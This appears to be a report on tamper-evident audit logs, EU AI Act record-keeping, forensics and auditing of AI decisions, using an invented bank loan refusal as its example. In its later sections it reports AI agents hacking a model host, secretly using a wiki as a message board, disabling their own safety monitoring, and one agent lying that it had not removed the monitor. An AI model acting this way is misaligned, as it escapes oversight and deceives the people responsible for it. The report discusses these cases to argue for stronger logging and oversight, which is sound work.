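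The bank's provider may not want to reveal its training records. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the provider instead publish a signed reference to the relevant entry, along with a few harmless details such as the model's version and a digital fingerprint of the model file. The bank can then confirm that it is running the model the provider approved, without seeing the training records.

The researchers have released a prototype, an open-source Python library named llm-audit-trail. Engineers add a few lines of code to a training program or web service, and managers record approvals, waivers and attestations with a separate command-line tool. Both kinds of record go into one text file, with one event per line. The prototype doesn't encrypt anything. The researchers leave the question of how auditors and regulators would use such a trail in practice to later studies.

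### One refusal as a log entry

The refusal of 12 March might look like this as the fifth entry in a new log. The fields are those Ojewale and colleagues propose, and the contents are invented.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| event_id | 5 |
| timestamp | 2026-03-12T10:42:07Z |
| system | loan-scoring |
| actor | scoring service |
| event_type | LoanScored |
| model_id | scorecard-7 |
| dataset_id | loans-2019-2024 |
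| deployment_id | web-applications-3 |
| details | application 30817; income 28,000; debt 12,000; missed payments 1; score 1; cutoff 2; refused; cutoff set in event 4 |
| prev_hash | 08ac… |
| curr_hash | d6f3… |
| sig (optional) | signature of the scoring service |

If the bank has kept scorecard-7, an investigator can run it on the three inputs and confirm that the score is 1. She can follow the reference to event 4 to find out who raised the cutoff, and use the dataset's name to find the loans that the points were based on. The employee's note about the letter becomes a later entry with the same application number.

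### The hash chain

The two hash fields protect the log. A *hash function* turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, while changing one letter gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. The prototype uses a standard function named SHA-256. In a *hash chain*, each entry's code also depends on the code before it:

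h(i) = H(entry i, h(i − 1))

The first entry has nothing before it, so the prototype uses the word "GENESIS" instead.

Suppose that before the refusal, a test found 20 late-bill cases among 2,500 applications. The bank's evaluation plan then required an employee to reread all refusals caused by late bills, but the head of lending waived this requirement. After the applicant complains, someone with access to the log changes "waives" to "orders" in the third entry. The codes below are shortened and invented.

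| Entry | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Provider trains scorecard-7 | a91f | a91f |
| 2. Test finds 20 late-bill cases | 3c70 | 3c70 |
| 3. Head of lending waives (now "orders") the rereading | e25b | 77d4 |
| 4. Head of lending raises the cutoff to 2 | 08ac | b19e |
| 5. Application 30817 refused | d6f3 | 402c |

An auditor who recalculates the chain finds that the hashes stop matching at entry 3. She knows somebody changed something there, but can't recover the original words from the hash. Replacing e25b with 77d4 wouldn't hide the change, because the bank calculated the stored hash of entry 4 from e25b.

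But an insider who can overwrite one stored hash can probably replace all three from entry 3 onwards with those in the right-hand column, which makes the chain consistent again. A computer can do this in seconds, even for a million entries.

She could also delete the last two entries. The remaining three would still form a valid chain, and the log would end before the refusal. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can recalculate the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the trail, but this detects shortening only if the auditor already has the latest hash from somewhere else or knows how many entries to expect.

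Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a log for AI agents, which carry out long series of actions. To test how much tampering a hash chain detects, they altered the log at ten positions among 10,000 entries. The chain alone detected all ten swaps of neighbouring entries, nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because there was no later entry to check it against. These results overstate the protection a chain gives, because the simulated attackers evidently didn't recalculate the later hashes, which would have hidden all the tampering from the chain alone.

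The chain also missed all ten *forks*. In a fork, the operator keeps two versions of the log that begin identically, each valid by itself, and shows one to the supervisor and the other to somebody else.

### Signatures and outside anchors

A digital signature makes it harder to recalculate the chain without detection. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Suppose the bank's logging software signs every entry with a key stored in a separate hardware device. A database administrator who changed entry 3 could recalculate the hashes but couldn't sign the new versions. Signatures offer much less protection against the bank's own management, which may control the key. They also don't reveal that the last two entries are missing.

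A signed receipt can reveal a missing record. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026), by an independent researcher, presents a logging system that returns a signed receipt for each recorded decision, including its number in the sequence. If the bank enclosed this receipt with its refusal letter, the applicant could produce it in October and demand the matching record. If her receipt was for the fifth entry, the bank couldn't plausibly say that the log had only ever contained three.

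A more general solution is *anchoring*, which means depositing the latest hash with someone the insider can't influence. If the bank sends the hash of entry 5 to its supervisor on the evening of 12 March, nobody can later rewrite or cut off the first five entries without creating a mismatch. The supervisor receives only a code, which reveals nothing about the applicants. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several ways to do this:

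| Where the hash goes | What an outsider has to trust |
|---|---|
| A file signed by the log's operator | The operator's signing key |
| A timestamping authority, which certifies when it received the hash | The authority |
| A transparency log, a register that only allows additions | The register's operator |
| A public blockchain | That the network keeps running and doesn't reverse its records |

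With anchoring, their recorder exposed all ten forks. They used a blockchain for the anchoring and measured its fees on a test network. At the prices they assumed, anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a network built on top of it.

Even $2.30 may be more than the bank needs to spend. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a public blockchain worthwhile when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on a neutral third party. The bank already has a supervisor, and could send it one hash a day for practically nothing. An insider could then rewrite an entry unnoticed only until the next hash was sent, which would leave at most a day's decisions exposed, or about 137. The supervisor would have to keep the hashes, and someone would have to compare them with the log occasionally.

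An anchor cannot correct an entry that was false when written, or reveal an action that was never logged, such as a loan that an employee approved through another system.

### Merkle trees

To check a single entry against an anchored hash, an auditor has to recalculate the chain from that entry to the anchor. If the bank anchored its log once a year, it would have to hand over most of a year's records to prove that the log contained one refusal from March.

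A *Merkle tree* avoids this. A program hashes every entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and continues until only one hash remains, called the *root*. The bank anchors the root. With eight entries, it can prove that entry 3 is in the log by supplying three hashes:

1. The auditor combines the hash of entry 3 with the hash of entry 4.
2. She combines the result with the joint hash of entries 1 and 2.
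3. She combines that result with the joint hash of entries 5 to 8.

If the calculation produces the anchored root, the entry was in the log and nobody has changed it since. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), which take up 640 bytes. The applicant's lawyer could check her entry without seeing anybody else's.

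Beshane's system took only 97 milliseconds to build and sign a tree for 100,000 records, and about 0.004 milliseconds to check one proof. Bindschaedler and colleagues make a small tree for every 100 entries and include the previous tree's result in each new one, so a missing batch can be detected.

### Personal data in a log that nobody can edit

The example entry contains the applicant's income and debt. The bank may have to correct or delete such data later, which is difficult in a log designed to expose every change. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping personal data out of the trail as far as possible and recording hashes or shortened summaries instead. The full data can stay in a separate store with stricter access controls. If the bank deletes the applicant's file from that store, the hash stays in the log, so the chain still matches.

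However, Beshane warns that hashing gives no confidentiality to data with few possible values. If the bank rounds income and debt to the nearest €100, up to €100,000 each, and allows up to nine missed payments, there are only about ten million combinations. Anyone with the log could hash them all within a minute and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the data before hashing it and to keep that number in the separate store. Once the bank deletes both the data and the number, guessing no longer works.

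Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event's contents with a separate key. An operator can then give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without exposing the others. The operator can also destroy keys to make data unreadable, but the researchers don't claim that this satisfies the GDPR's rules on deletion.

### Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires much less than the designs above. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to recognising when the system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use.

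The article lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. These logs must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The article has no such list for credit scoring, so the software company has to decide what is relevant.

Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, describe five common faults in logging:

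- The log leaves out some kinds of event.
- Entries lack fields such as the time, the output or the operator.
- The organisation deletes the log too early.
- Staff make entries by hand, or the system records only a sample.
- Entries don't show which version of the system was running.

The last fault would be the most damaging for the applicant, because nobody could recalculate her score with confidence.

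Article 12 also doesn't require a hash chain or any other protection against tampering. A company could record the right events in an ordinary file that its administrators can edit and still have a good argument that it complies with the article. Buscemi and colleagues include tamper-evident logs among their checks for the AI Act, but they took that check from an auditors' manual.

The article covers events that a system records automatically, so approvals and waivers fit it poorly. *Record-Keeping*, aai-institute's guide for engineers, matches the article's purposes with technical records: logs of individual predictions, records of training experiments and versions of datasets. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs are insufficient where people and AI work together, since many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight.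 The bank's log might show that an employee confirmed a refusal four seconds after the score appeared, but showing whether she had read the letter would take a different kind of record.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Article 26 gives deployers the same duty, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Banks are unlikely to rely on the six-month minimum, because both articles require financial institutions to keep the logs with the documents they hold under financial services law. The minimum would be short for loan decisions, since a bank that kept its logs for exactly six months would have deleted those for an applicant refused in March before she complained in October.

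Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. If the software company runs the model on its own servers, the bank may have no logs. The contract should therefore specify who keeps the logs, for how long, and how quickly the bank can get a copy.

### The logging standard

Technical standards are supposed to supply the details that the AI Act omits. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, sets out common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, and a model for organising the information. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* adds that organisations should use the standard with a risk management system. This makes sense because the bank has to know which harms to look for before it can tell which events matter.

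Voting on an earlier draft of the international standard for AI system logging ran from November 2025 to February 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, 2026). Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the standard had reached its final draft by June. A related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage and open for comment. Smith explains that the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one connects it to the AI Act.

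The European standard matters more to a company that wants legal certainty. Once the European Union cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the corresponding requirements. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that EN 18286, a standard on quality management, was cited there in October 2026. A company building a logging system now can consult the drafts, but following them doesn't yet give it that presumption.

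### Records that never reach the log

Hashes protect only what the system has written, and some systems lose records without any tampering. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a log that several programs used at once. In the main tests, where actions ran one after another, the log was complete. When programs wrote simultaneously, records disappeared without any warning:

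| Programs writing at once | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Programs that add to the same file at the same moment can overwrite or break up each other's lines, and Jing also found 12 damaged lines. If the bank lost records at the lowest of these rates, 4,830 of its 50,000 applications would be missing from the log each year. It would probably lose far fewer, because with 137 decisions a day its programs would seldom write at the same moment. But busy periods would produce the most gaps, and a bank that tested its log with one application at a time would miss the problem.

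A hash chain won't necessarily expose such a loss. If an entry never reached the file, the next entry may link to the one before the missing entry. The bank can catch the problem by checking that the number of logged decisions equals the number of letters it sent.

Jing solved the problem by letting only one program write at a time and forcing each record onto the disk before continuing. No records were lost in five repeated tests with up to eight programs, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Jing's software had also been silently skipping damaged lines when it read the log, so it needed a separate check that counted them.

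Forcing records onto the disk matters even with a single program. An operating system usually holds new data in memory for a moment before storing it permanently, and a power cut during that moment erases it. If the bank has already told the applicant that she was refused, the decision exists but the record doesn't. Beshane measured what it costs to wait, using four parallel processes on an Apple M4 Pro computer:

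| What the system does before it replies | Typical delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Applies its rules, with no record | 0.001 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Writes and signs a record, possibly still in memory | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Also waits until the record is on the disk | 16 ms | about 242 |

Adding parallel processes didn't help, because the system has to put all its records in a single order. With eight processes, the delay doubled to about 32 milliseconds and the number of requests per second hardly changed.

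A company that checks thousands of card payments a second would have to redesign such a system before using it. The bank, however, could process a whole year's applications in about three and a half minutes at 242 requests per second, and no applicant will notice a delay of 16 milliseconds. The bank should therefore always wait for each record to reach the disk before replying. Where a system can't wait, Beshane's receipts at least show, after a crash, whether the record was already safe when the system replied.

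The protective measures add little time or storage. The complete recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues typically took 0.048 milliseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. If the bank wrote two entries for each application, a year's log would take up about 51 megabytes.

Reading a long log can be slower than writing to it. In Jing's log of 50,000 lines, finding the newest record took 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest took 676. After Jing changed the software to read backwards from the end, these times fell to 0.83 and 228 milliseconds. The difference wouldn't matter to an investigator looking into one complaint, but Jing's software also consults the log before it acts, for example to check whether someone has already used an approval. An attacker could slow the whole system by repeatedly asking it about very old approvals.

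## What records can and cannot show after something goes wrong

The applicant whom the bank refused on 12 March appeals in October, and an ombudsman sends an investigator. The bank hands over its log, and the hashes match the copies that its supervisor kept, so he can assume that nobody has altered it. He has five questions:

| Question | What he finds in the log | What else he needs |
|---|---|---|
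| Which version ran? | scorecard-7 | Nothing |
| On what data? | Past loans from 2019 to 2024; her income, debt and one missed payment | Her bank statements, to check that the payment was really missed |
| Who approved it? | The head of lending raised the cutoff; no entry approves the scorecard itself | Emails and interviews |
| Why was the score 1? | Her inputs and the result | The scorecard, or an explanation method if the model is a black box |
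| Was the refusal wrong? | Only whether the bank followed its own rules | Evidence about who repays, and a standard to judge the bank by |

The version is the easiest to establish, provided that the software recorded the model it loaded and not a label somebody typed into a settings file. The missing approval is harder to interpret, because the log would look the same whether nobody approved scorecard-7 or a manager approved it by email. If the bank's rules required an approval entry before every release, the gap would at least prove that somebody broke them.

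Solozobov (2026) points out in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that a decision record contains the information the system received, which may differ from what it should have received. If a credit bureau confused an applicant with someone else, the log will accurately show the missed payment that the bureau reported, even though the applicant didn't miss it.

The investigator can work out the score by hand from the scorecard. For a boosted-tree model, he would need a method such as SHAP.

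The best evidence of whether the applicant would have repaid comes from the bank's trial loans, in which 20 of the 30 borrowers kept up their payments. If she resembles them, her chance of repaying was about two in three, though with so few borrowers it could be from a half to four fifths. The investigator still has to decide whether a bank may refuse people with those odds.

Most wrongful refusals never reach an investigator, because they are discovered only if the applicant complains. If the bank wrongly refuses 400 people a year over a late bill and 5% of them complain, 20 people complain. The log entries for the other 380 look just like those for correct refusals.

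### Sequence and cause

Ojewale and colleagues concede that an audit trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another. In their example of a chatbot that recommended an unsuitable mortgage, investigators could quickly find the chatbot's version, settings and approvals in the trail. They would still have to analyse other logs and interview staff to find out why this customer got bad advice.

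Suppose the loan log shows that the bank installed a retrained model on 1 April, and that approvals fell from 60% of applications in March to 50% in April. The new model may have caused the fall, but a large local employer also closed that week. The log alone can't show how much each contributed, but it preserves what the bank needs to run April's applications through the old model. If the old model would have approved 52% of them, the change in applicants accounts for eight of the ten percentage points and the new model for two. Running March's applications through the new model might give a slightly different split.

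Even a test can show that a single refusal had several causes. The applicant would have got her loan under the old cutoff, or without the missed payment, or if she had owed less than €10,000. She will probably care most about the debt, which she can reduce, while the ombudsman may care more about who raised the cutoff and why.

### From a log entry to a legal finding

Suppose the log also shows that an employee confirmed the refusal. She may have had the authority to overrule the score and enough time to read the file, or the software may have offered her only one button. The log entry would be the same in either case, so the investigator can't tell from it which occurred. The difference matters legally because the GDPR's right to an explanation covers decisions based solely on automated processing.

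Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, builds a general criterion on this kind of problem. A record can support a finding only if some procedure could work out from the record whether the finding is true. For yes-or-no findings about particular events, Janssen argues that the record must contain two things: a link between each event and the relevant legal category, and the relation on which the finding depends, such as who had authority at the time or where a piece of information came from. The report applies this to four findings:

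| Finding | What an ordinary log shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the organisation? | A program sent a file | Whether the file held protected data and whether the recipient was outside |
| Could a human have intervened? | The decision went ahead | Whether someone had the authority and the time to stop it |
| Did an information barrier hold? | One agent read a confidential file and another sent a message to traders | Whether the message drew on the file |
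| Was delegated authority valid? | A deputy used it | Whether it covered this case and was still in force at that moment |

In the information barrier example, both agents had permission for what they did. Any breach lies in the connection between the two actions, and an investigator could read every log entry without finding it.

Janssen applies the criterion to the AI Act. A plain log may satisfy part of Article 12's duty to record events but give the bank no evidence that it met Article 14, which requires that people be able to understand a high-risk system, intervene in its operation and override it.

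The argument is nearly true by definition, since nobody can read from a record what it leaves out. Janssen accepts that it would be trivial if organisations' existing logs contained enough, and has designed an experiment to find out. Three panels of experts would judge the same cases. One would use a plain log, the second a log that also shows where information came from, and the third a log that adds the legal categories as well. If the panel with the plain log did as well as the panel with the fullest one, the criterion would be false or trivial. Janssen has not yet reported any results.

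The bank can list the facts it may one day have to prove and test whether its records would capture them. For each fact, it can invent one case in which the fact is true and one in which it is false, then check whether the two would leave different entries. For the employee's decision, the bank would need to log which options the screen offered and what authority she had. Passing this test doesn't guarantee that a record is truthful, and the test doesn't cover fairness, because a finding that the bank treats young applicants worse depends on many decisions.

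### Full, partial and no access

How far an investigator gets also depends on which parts of the system he can reach. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, follow an invented case in which an AI assistant at a financial advice firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have planted bad examples in its training data, corrupted a document it consults or hidden instructions in text it reads. An update or a weak permission check could also be responsible, and investigators shouldn't assume that there was an attack at all. Three parties investigate:

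| Investigator | Evidence within reach | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider, with full access | The model's weights, training data and settings | Poisoned training examples led to the behaviour | High |
| The advice firm, with partial access | Prompts, documents, logs and records of the assistant's actions | The suspect document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour, and the permission checks ran as configured | Medium |
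| A regulator, with no access | Inputs and outputs | The behaviour is systematic, but its cause is unclear | Low |

"High" may be generous, because Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. The provider also has a stake in the answer, and if the cause had been a careless update, the regulator would have depended on the provider to say so.

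Each investigator collects, preserves and analyses evidence, then reports on it. They should start with whatever will disappear soonest. The contents of the chips' memory may last less than a second, and the exact text that the system assembled for the model is usually lost when the request ends unless somebody has arranged to save it. Logs last longer, and document stores survive but keep changing. The weights and training data last longest and are often the most useful for finding the origin of a fault, but the provider usually holds them, so the organisation that first notices the harm is likely to have the least access to its cause.

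To preserve the evidence, investigators hash and sign the files that don't change, take dated snapshots of those that do, and record everyone who handles them. In their report, they state how confident they are in each claim and what they could not examine. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not yet tested this workflow on a set of real investigations.

An investigation at OpenAI gives some idea of the difference that access makes. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, two people from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days working at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. Its opening statement says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to take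 METR's word for that, but METR's access put it in a position to judge.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers and rebuilt deleted pages from its edit history. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, OpenAI's agents had been using the wiki as a message board, and the company had kept quiet about it for weeks. The day after the researchers published their report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. The edit history can show what the agents wrote and when, but finding out why they wrote it requires records that OpenAI holds.

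### Running the decision again

Investigators can examine the scorecard's decision by repeating it, but this may not work for the language model that read the applicant's letter and recommended against reopening her case.

A language model usually picks each word partly at random. Suppose the investigator submits the same letter and file 20 times, and the model recommends refusal 14 times and reopening six times. The original recommendation to refuse was a likely result, but the applicant could fairly complain that the model might have recommended reopening her case on a second attempt.

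If none of the 20 runs recommends refusal, he can conclude with 95% confidence that the system he is testing does so less than about 14% of the time. The applicant may have been unlucky in March, or the system may have changed since. Providers sometimes update a model without telling customers, and withdraw old versions, so the March model may no longer be available. The result can also depend on the settings, the documents the system retrieved and which model the provider's software sent the request to.

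Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for *model version attestation*, a verifiable, dated link between an output and the exact version, settings and documents that produced it. With this link, the investigator could check whether he was testing the right system, but he couldn't recover a version the provider had deleted. The AI Act doesn't yet define such a mechanism. For now, the bank could ask its provider to keep each version available for as long as applicants can appeal.

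### The deployer's duty and the provider's evidence

The bank has to answer for the refusal, but the software company may hold most of the evidence. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026), Piernot and Ana Jankov argue that EU law is getting better at settling which organisation has a legal duty, but that reconstructing how a decision was made is still harder. Companies that connect their software to an AI service often log what they sent and what came back, but not the model version, the full prompt, the documents retrieved, the thresholds or any later processing of the answer.

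Suppose the provider calculates the score on its own servers and the bank applies the cutoff. Reconstructing a refusal then requires both companies' logs and a way to match them. If the provider uses request numbers and the bank uses application numbers, the only field the logs share may be the time. A shared reference number for each application would solve this, and would take very little work if both companies agreed on it at the start. One company may also delete its entries before the other does.

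Dehghantanha and Homayoun explain that under the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities, and that if it can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duties. The bank might then have to report on a model that it has never been able to examine. Investigators also have no standard procedure for getting evidence from a provider, so the bank depends on its contract.

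### Decisions made by several agents

Suppose the bank now hands the letters to a group of AI agents. A coordinator receives each case, asks one agent to fetch the payment record and another to summarise the letter, and combines their answers into a recommendation. Several agents now contribute to the decision, and each may keep its own log or discard its working when it finishes.

Solozobov rated four kinds of system on how many of six types of evidence they produce by design. The six types include the decision's logic, its thresholds and any human override. Systems with fixed rules scored five, mixtures of models and rules three, trained models with human reviewers one, and groups of agents zero. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, but the order stays the same if systems get half credit for evidence that extra tools could recover.

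To fill the gap, Solozobov proposes joined records, in which every agent logs the task it received, the limits on its authority, the rules it checked and what it passed on. Each entry also names the step that gave rise to it. A simplified record for the applicant's letter might look like this:

| Step | Follows from | Agent | Task and limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Coordinator | Review the letter; may recommend but not decide | Starts steps 2 and 3 |
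| 2 | 1 | Records agent | Fetch the payment record; may not change it | Two missed payments |
| 3 | 1 | Letter agent | Summarise the letter | Her employer paid her late once |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | Coordinator | Combine the results | Recommends against reopening |

The original log entry has only one missed payment, so an investigator would look at step 2 and might find that the agent had fetched someone else's record. Without the second column, the investigator would have to pick these four lines out of hundreds from other cases.

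Nobody has yet built or tested Solozobov's full proposal, and it depends on every agent cooperating. If the letter agent runs on another company's model, the bank can't force that company to reveal which rules the model checked. An agent may also give a reason that didn't influence what it did, so Solozobov wants independent evidence for each stated reason. For example, if the records agent reports that it confirmed the applicant's identity, the database should have an entry for that check.

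Finding the step that went wrong is hard even with a full log. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) tested software that reads the log of a failed task and names the agent and the step responsible. The software found the right agent about 77% of the time, but the right step in only 29% of failures from hand-crafted systems and 52% from automatically generated ones. A newer method, in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), is better at finding the step, but every method compared in that paper is still markedly worse at finding the step than the agent.

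*DoVer* (2025) illustrates that some logs don't point clearly to any one step, so it debugs by intervening in the system. The bank could similarly correct the payment record in step 2 and rerun the later steps. If the coordinator usually recommended reopening the case with the corrected record, and usually didn't with the wrong one, the bank would have good evidence that the wrong record was the cause.

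### Agents that weaken their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while doing routine work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), each agent considered whether to preserve the safeguard but took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken it. One then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

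Two cases are too few to show how often this happens. But they do show why an investigator shouldn't treat an agent's account of its own actions as a record of them, and why an agent shouldn't control the software that monitors it. The bank should run its logging as a separate service that agents can add entries to but can't edit or switch off. The systems that agents use should also keep their own logs, so that an investigator can spot missing entries, for example when the payment database recorded three requests and the agent's log contains only two.

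The bank also needs to notice when entries stop, which a hash chain alone doesn't reveal. The bank makes about 137 loan decisions a day, so a working day without entries should trigger an alert to someone who doesn't rely on the agents to report the gap.

### Privacy and the surveillance of workers

Every extra field in a log adds data that a thief could steal or an employer could misuse. At 50,000 applications a year, six months of logs cover 25,000 applications and five years of logs cover 250,000, so a leak of the longer log would expose ten times as many applications. But six months would be too short for the applicant who appealed in October.

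Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping personal data to a minimum. That works for the scorecard, because anyone can reproduce its result from three inputs. But an investigator can't judge the language model's recommendation without the letter, which may describe an illness or a divorce. The bank could tell applicants in the refusal how long they have to appeal, keep the letters for that period, and then delete them unless a dispute is still open.

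Employees also worry that records will be used to monitor them. To prove that an employee read a letter before confirming a refusal, the bank could record when she opened it, how far she scrolled and how long she took. A manager could use the same data to rank staff by speed, and employees who knew this would have a reason to read less carefully. Ojewale and colleagues warn that having logs should not legitimise surveilling workers, and that access to logs should itself be open to audit.

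The bank can get most of the evidence less intrusively by asking the employee to write a sentence or two about what the letter said and why it didn't change the outcome. She could paste the same sentence into every case, but a reviewer who read 20 cases would notice. The bank could still measure how quickly its lending department as a whole confirms refusals, and let only people handling an open complaint see individual employees' records.

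## Who checks the evidence, and what follows

The ombudsman's investigator examined one refusal because one applicant appealed. An auditor doesn't have to wait for a complaint. She can choose which files to open, including those of the 380 people whom the bank wrongly refused over a late bill and who never complained. How much she achieves depends on what she can see, who pays her and whether anyone has to act on her findings. Four kinds of auditor might examine the bank's model:

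| Auditor | Access | Independence | Power to compel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's own audit department | Nearly everything, including staff and drafts | Low, because the bank employs them | None, but they can report to the board |
| A firm the bank hires | Whatever the contract allows | Partial, because the bank chooses and pays the firm | None, but the firm can refuse to sign |
| Journalists and academics | Usually only outputs and published documents | High | None, except through publicity |
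| The financial supervisor | Whatever the law lets it demand | High | Can order changes and impose fines |

The bank's managers can ignore their internal auditors, who know the most about the model, but not the supervisor, which may know very little about it. How much a checker knows, and whether it uses its powers, can vary. Lighthouse Reports learned far more about Amsterdam's welfare model than journalists usually can, because the city handed the model over. A supervisor with two specialists for 100 banks may never use its powers.

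### Auditing one's own employer

The best-known procedure for internal audits comes from Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, most of whom worked at Google. It takes place before launch and has five stages:

- *Scoping*: the auditors review what the system is for and whom it could harm.
- *Mapping*: they find out who built which part, interview those people, and start a *failure modes and effects analysis*, a systematic list of the ways the system could fail. Aircraft engineers have long used such lists.
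- *Artifact collection*: they gather the documents that the developers should have written, and note which are missing.
- *Testing*: they try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious risks on the list.
- *Reflection*: they compare the results with the organisation's declared principles, agree on repairs with the engineers and write a report.

The bank could have found the missing approval of scorecard-7 at the third stage, before using the scorecard to refuse anyone. An outside reviewer who arrives after launch can only document that the approval was missing.

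Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two invented projects, a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile and a tool that screens reports of child abuse. The booth may need more varied training photographs and a way to switch off the automatic trigger. The screening tool could separate a family or leave a child in danger, so the company might cancel it after the audit. Cancelling is much easier before launch, which is the main argument for auditing early.

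The projects are invented, so they can't show whether a real company would cancel one. The paper concedes that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and that internal audits in aviation and pharmaceuticals are one part of a wider system of checks. It also doesn't say how large a difference between groups an auditor should accept. Unless the bank sets that limit beforehand, its auditors will have to negotiate it with colleagues who want to launch the model.

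### Self-assessment under Article 43

Article 43 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, determines who checks a high-risk system before it goes on sale. For credit scoring, hiring and nearly all other stand-alone uses, the provider does the check itself. It verifies that its quality management meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that it developed the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark.

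The exception is biometrics, such as face recognition, where the provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied the official European standards or equivalent specifications. Otherwise it needs a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. AI inside a medical device or another regulated product goes through that product's existing procedure, which often involves a notified body too.

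The bank's credit model will therefore carry a CE mark based on the software company's own assessment. The Act's preamble presents this as a starting position, on the grounds that professional certifiers have more experience with product safety than with uses like credit scoring. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to those uses.

A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. If the software company describes in advance how it will retrain the model each quarter, it can do so without a new assessment.

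Independent checking happens after the sale, if at all. Authorities can demand the documentation and, where documents and tests don't settle the matter, the source code. They can order the provider to correct or withdraw the system, and the fine for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. But an authority has to suspect a problem before it uses these powers.

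### Effective challenge in American banks

American banks have had independent checks on their models for much longer. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It told banks to have each model validated by people who had not built or used it and had no stake in the result. Its central idea was *effective challenge*, which it defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limits and bring about changes.

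According to the guidance, effective challenge requires incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus rises with the number of loans has the wrong incentives. One who can't follow a boosted-tree model lacks competence, and one whom the head of lending can overrule lacks influence.

The validator first asks whether the model makes sense, for example whether the bank has a reason to treat one missed payment like ten. She then monitors whether the model still works as conditions change, and compares its predictions with what happened. Suppose the scorecard predicts that 88% of borrowers with 2 points will repay, and 850 out of 1,000 do. If the prediction were right, the number who repay would fall between 860 and 900 about 95% of the time, so the scorecard is probably too optimistic.

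The same comparison gives her no information about applicants the bank refused. SR 11-7 mainly addressed a bank's losses, bad business decisions and damaged reputation, so a bank could follow it well and still refuse hundreds of reliable people.

On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced it with guidance they issued jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The new guidance is "expected to be most relevant" to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It covers AI models in general but excludes generative AI and AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The regulators also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit scoring models, which is listed in Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk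 Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

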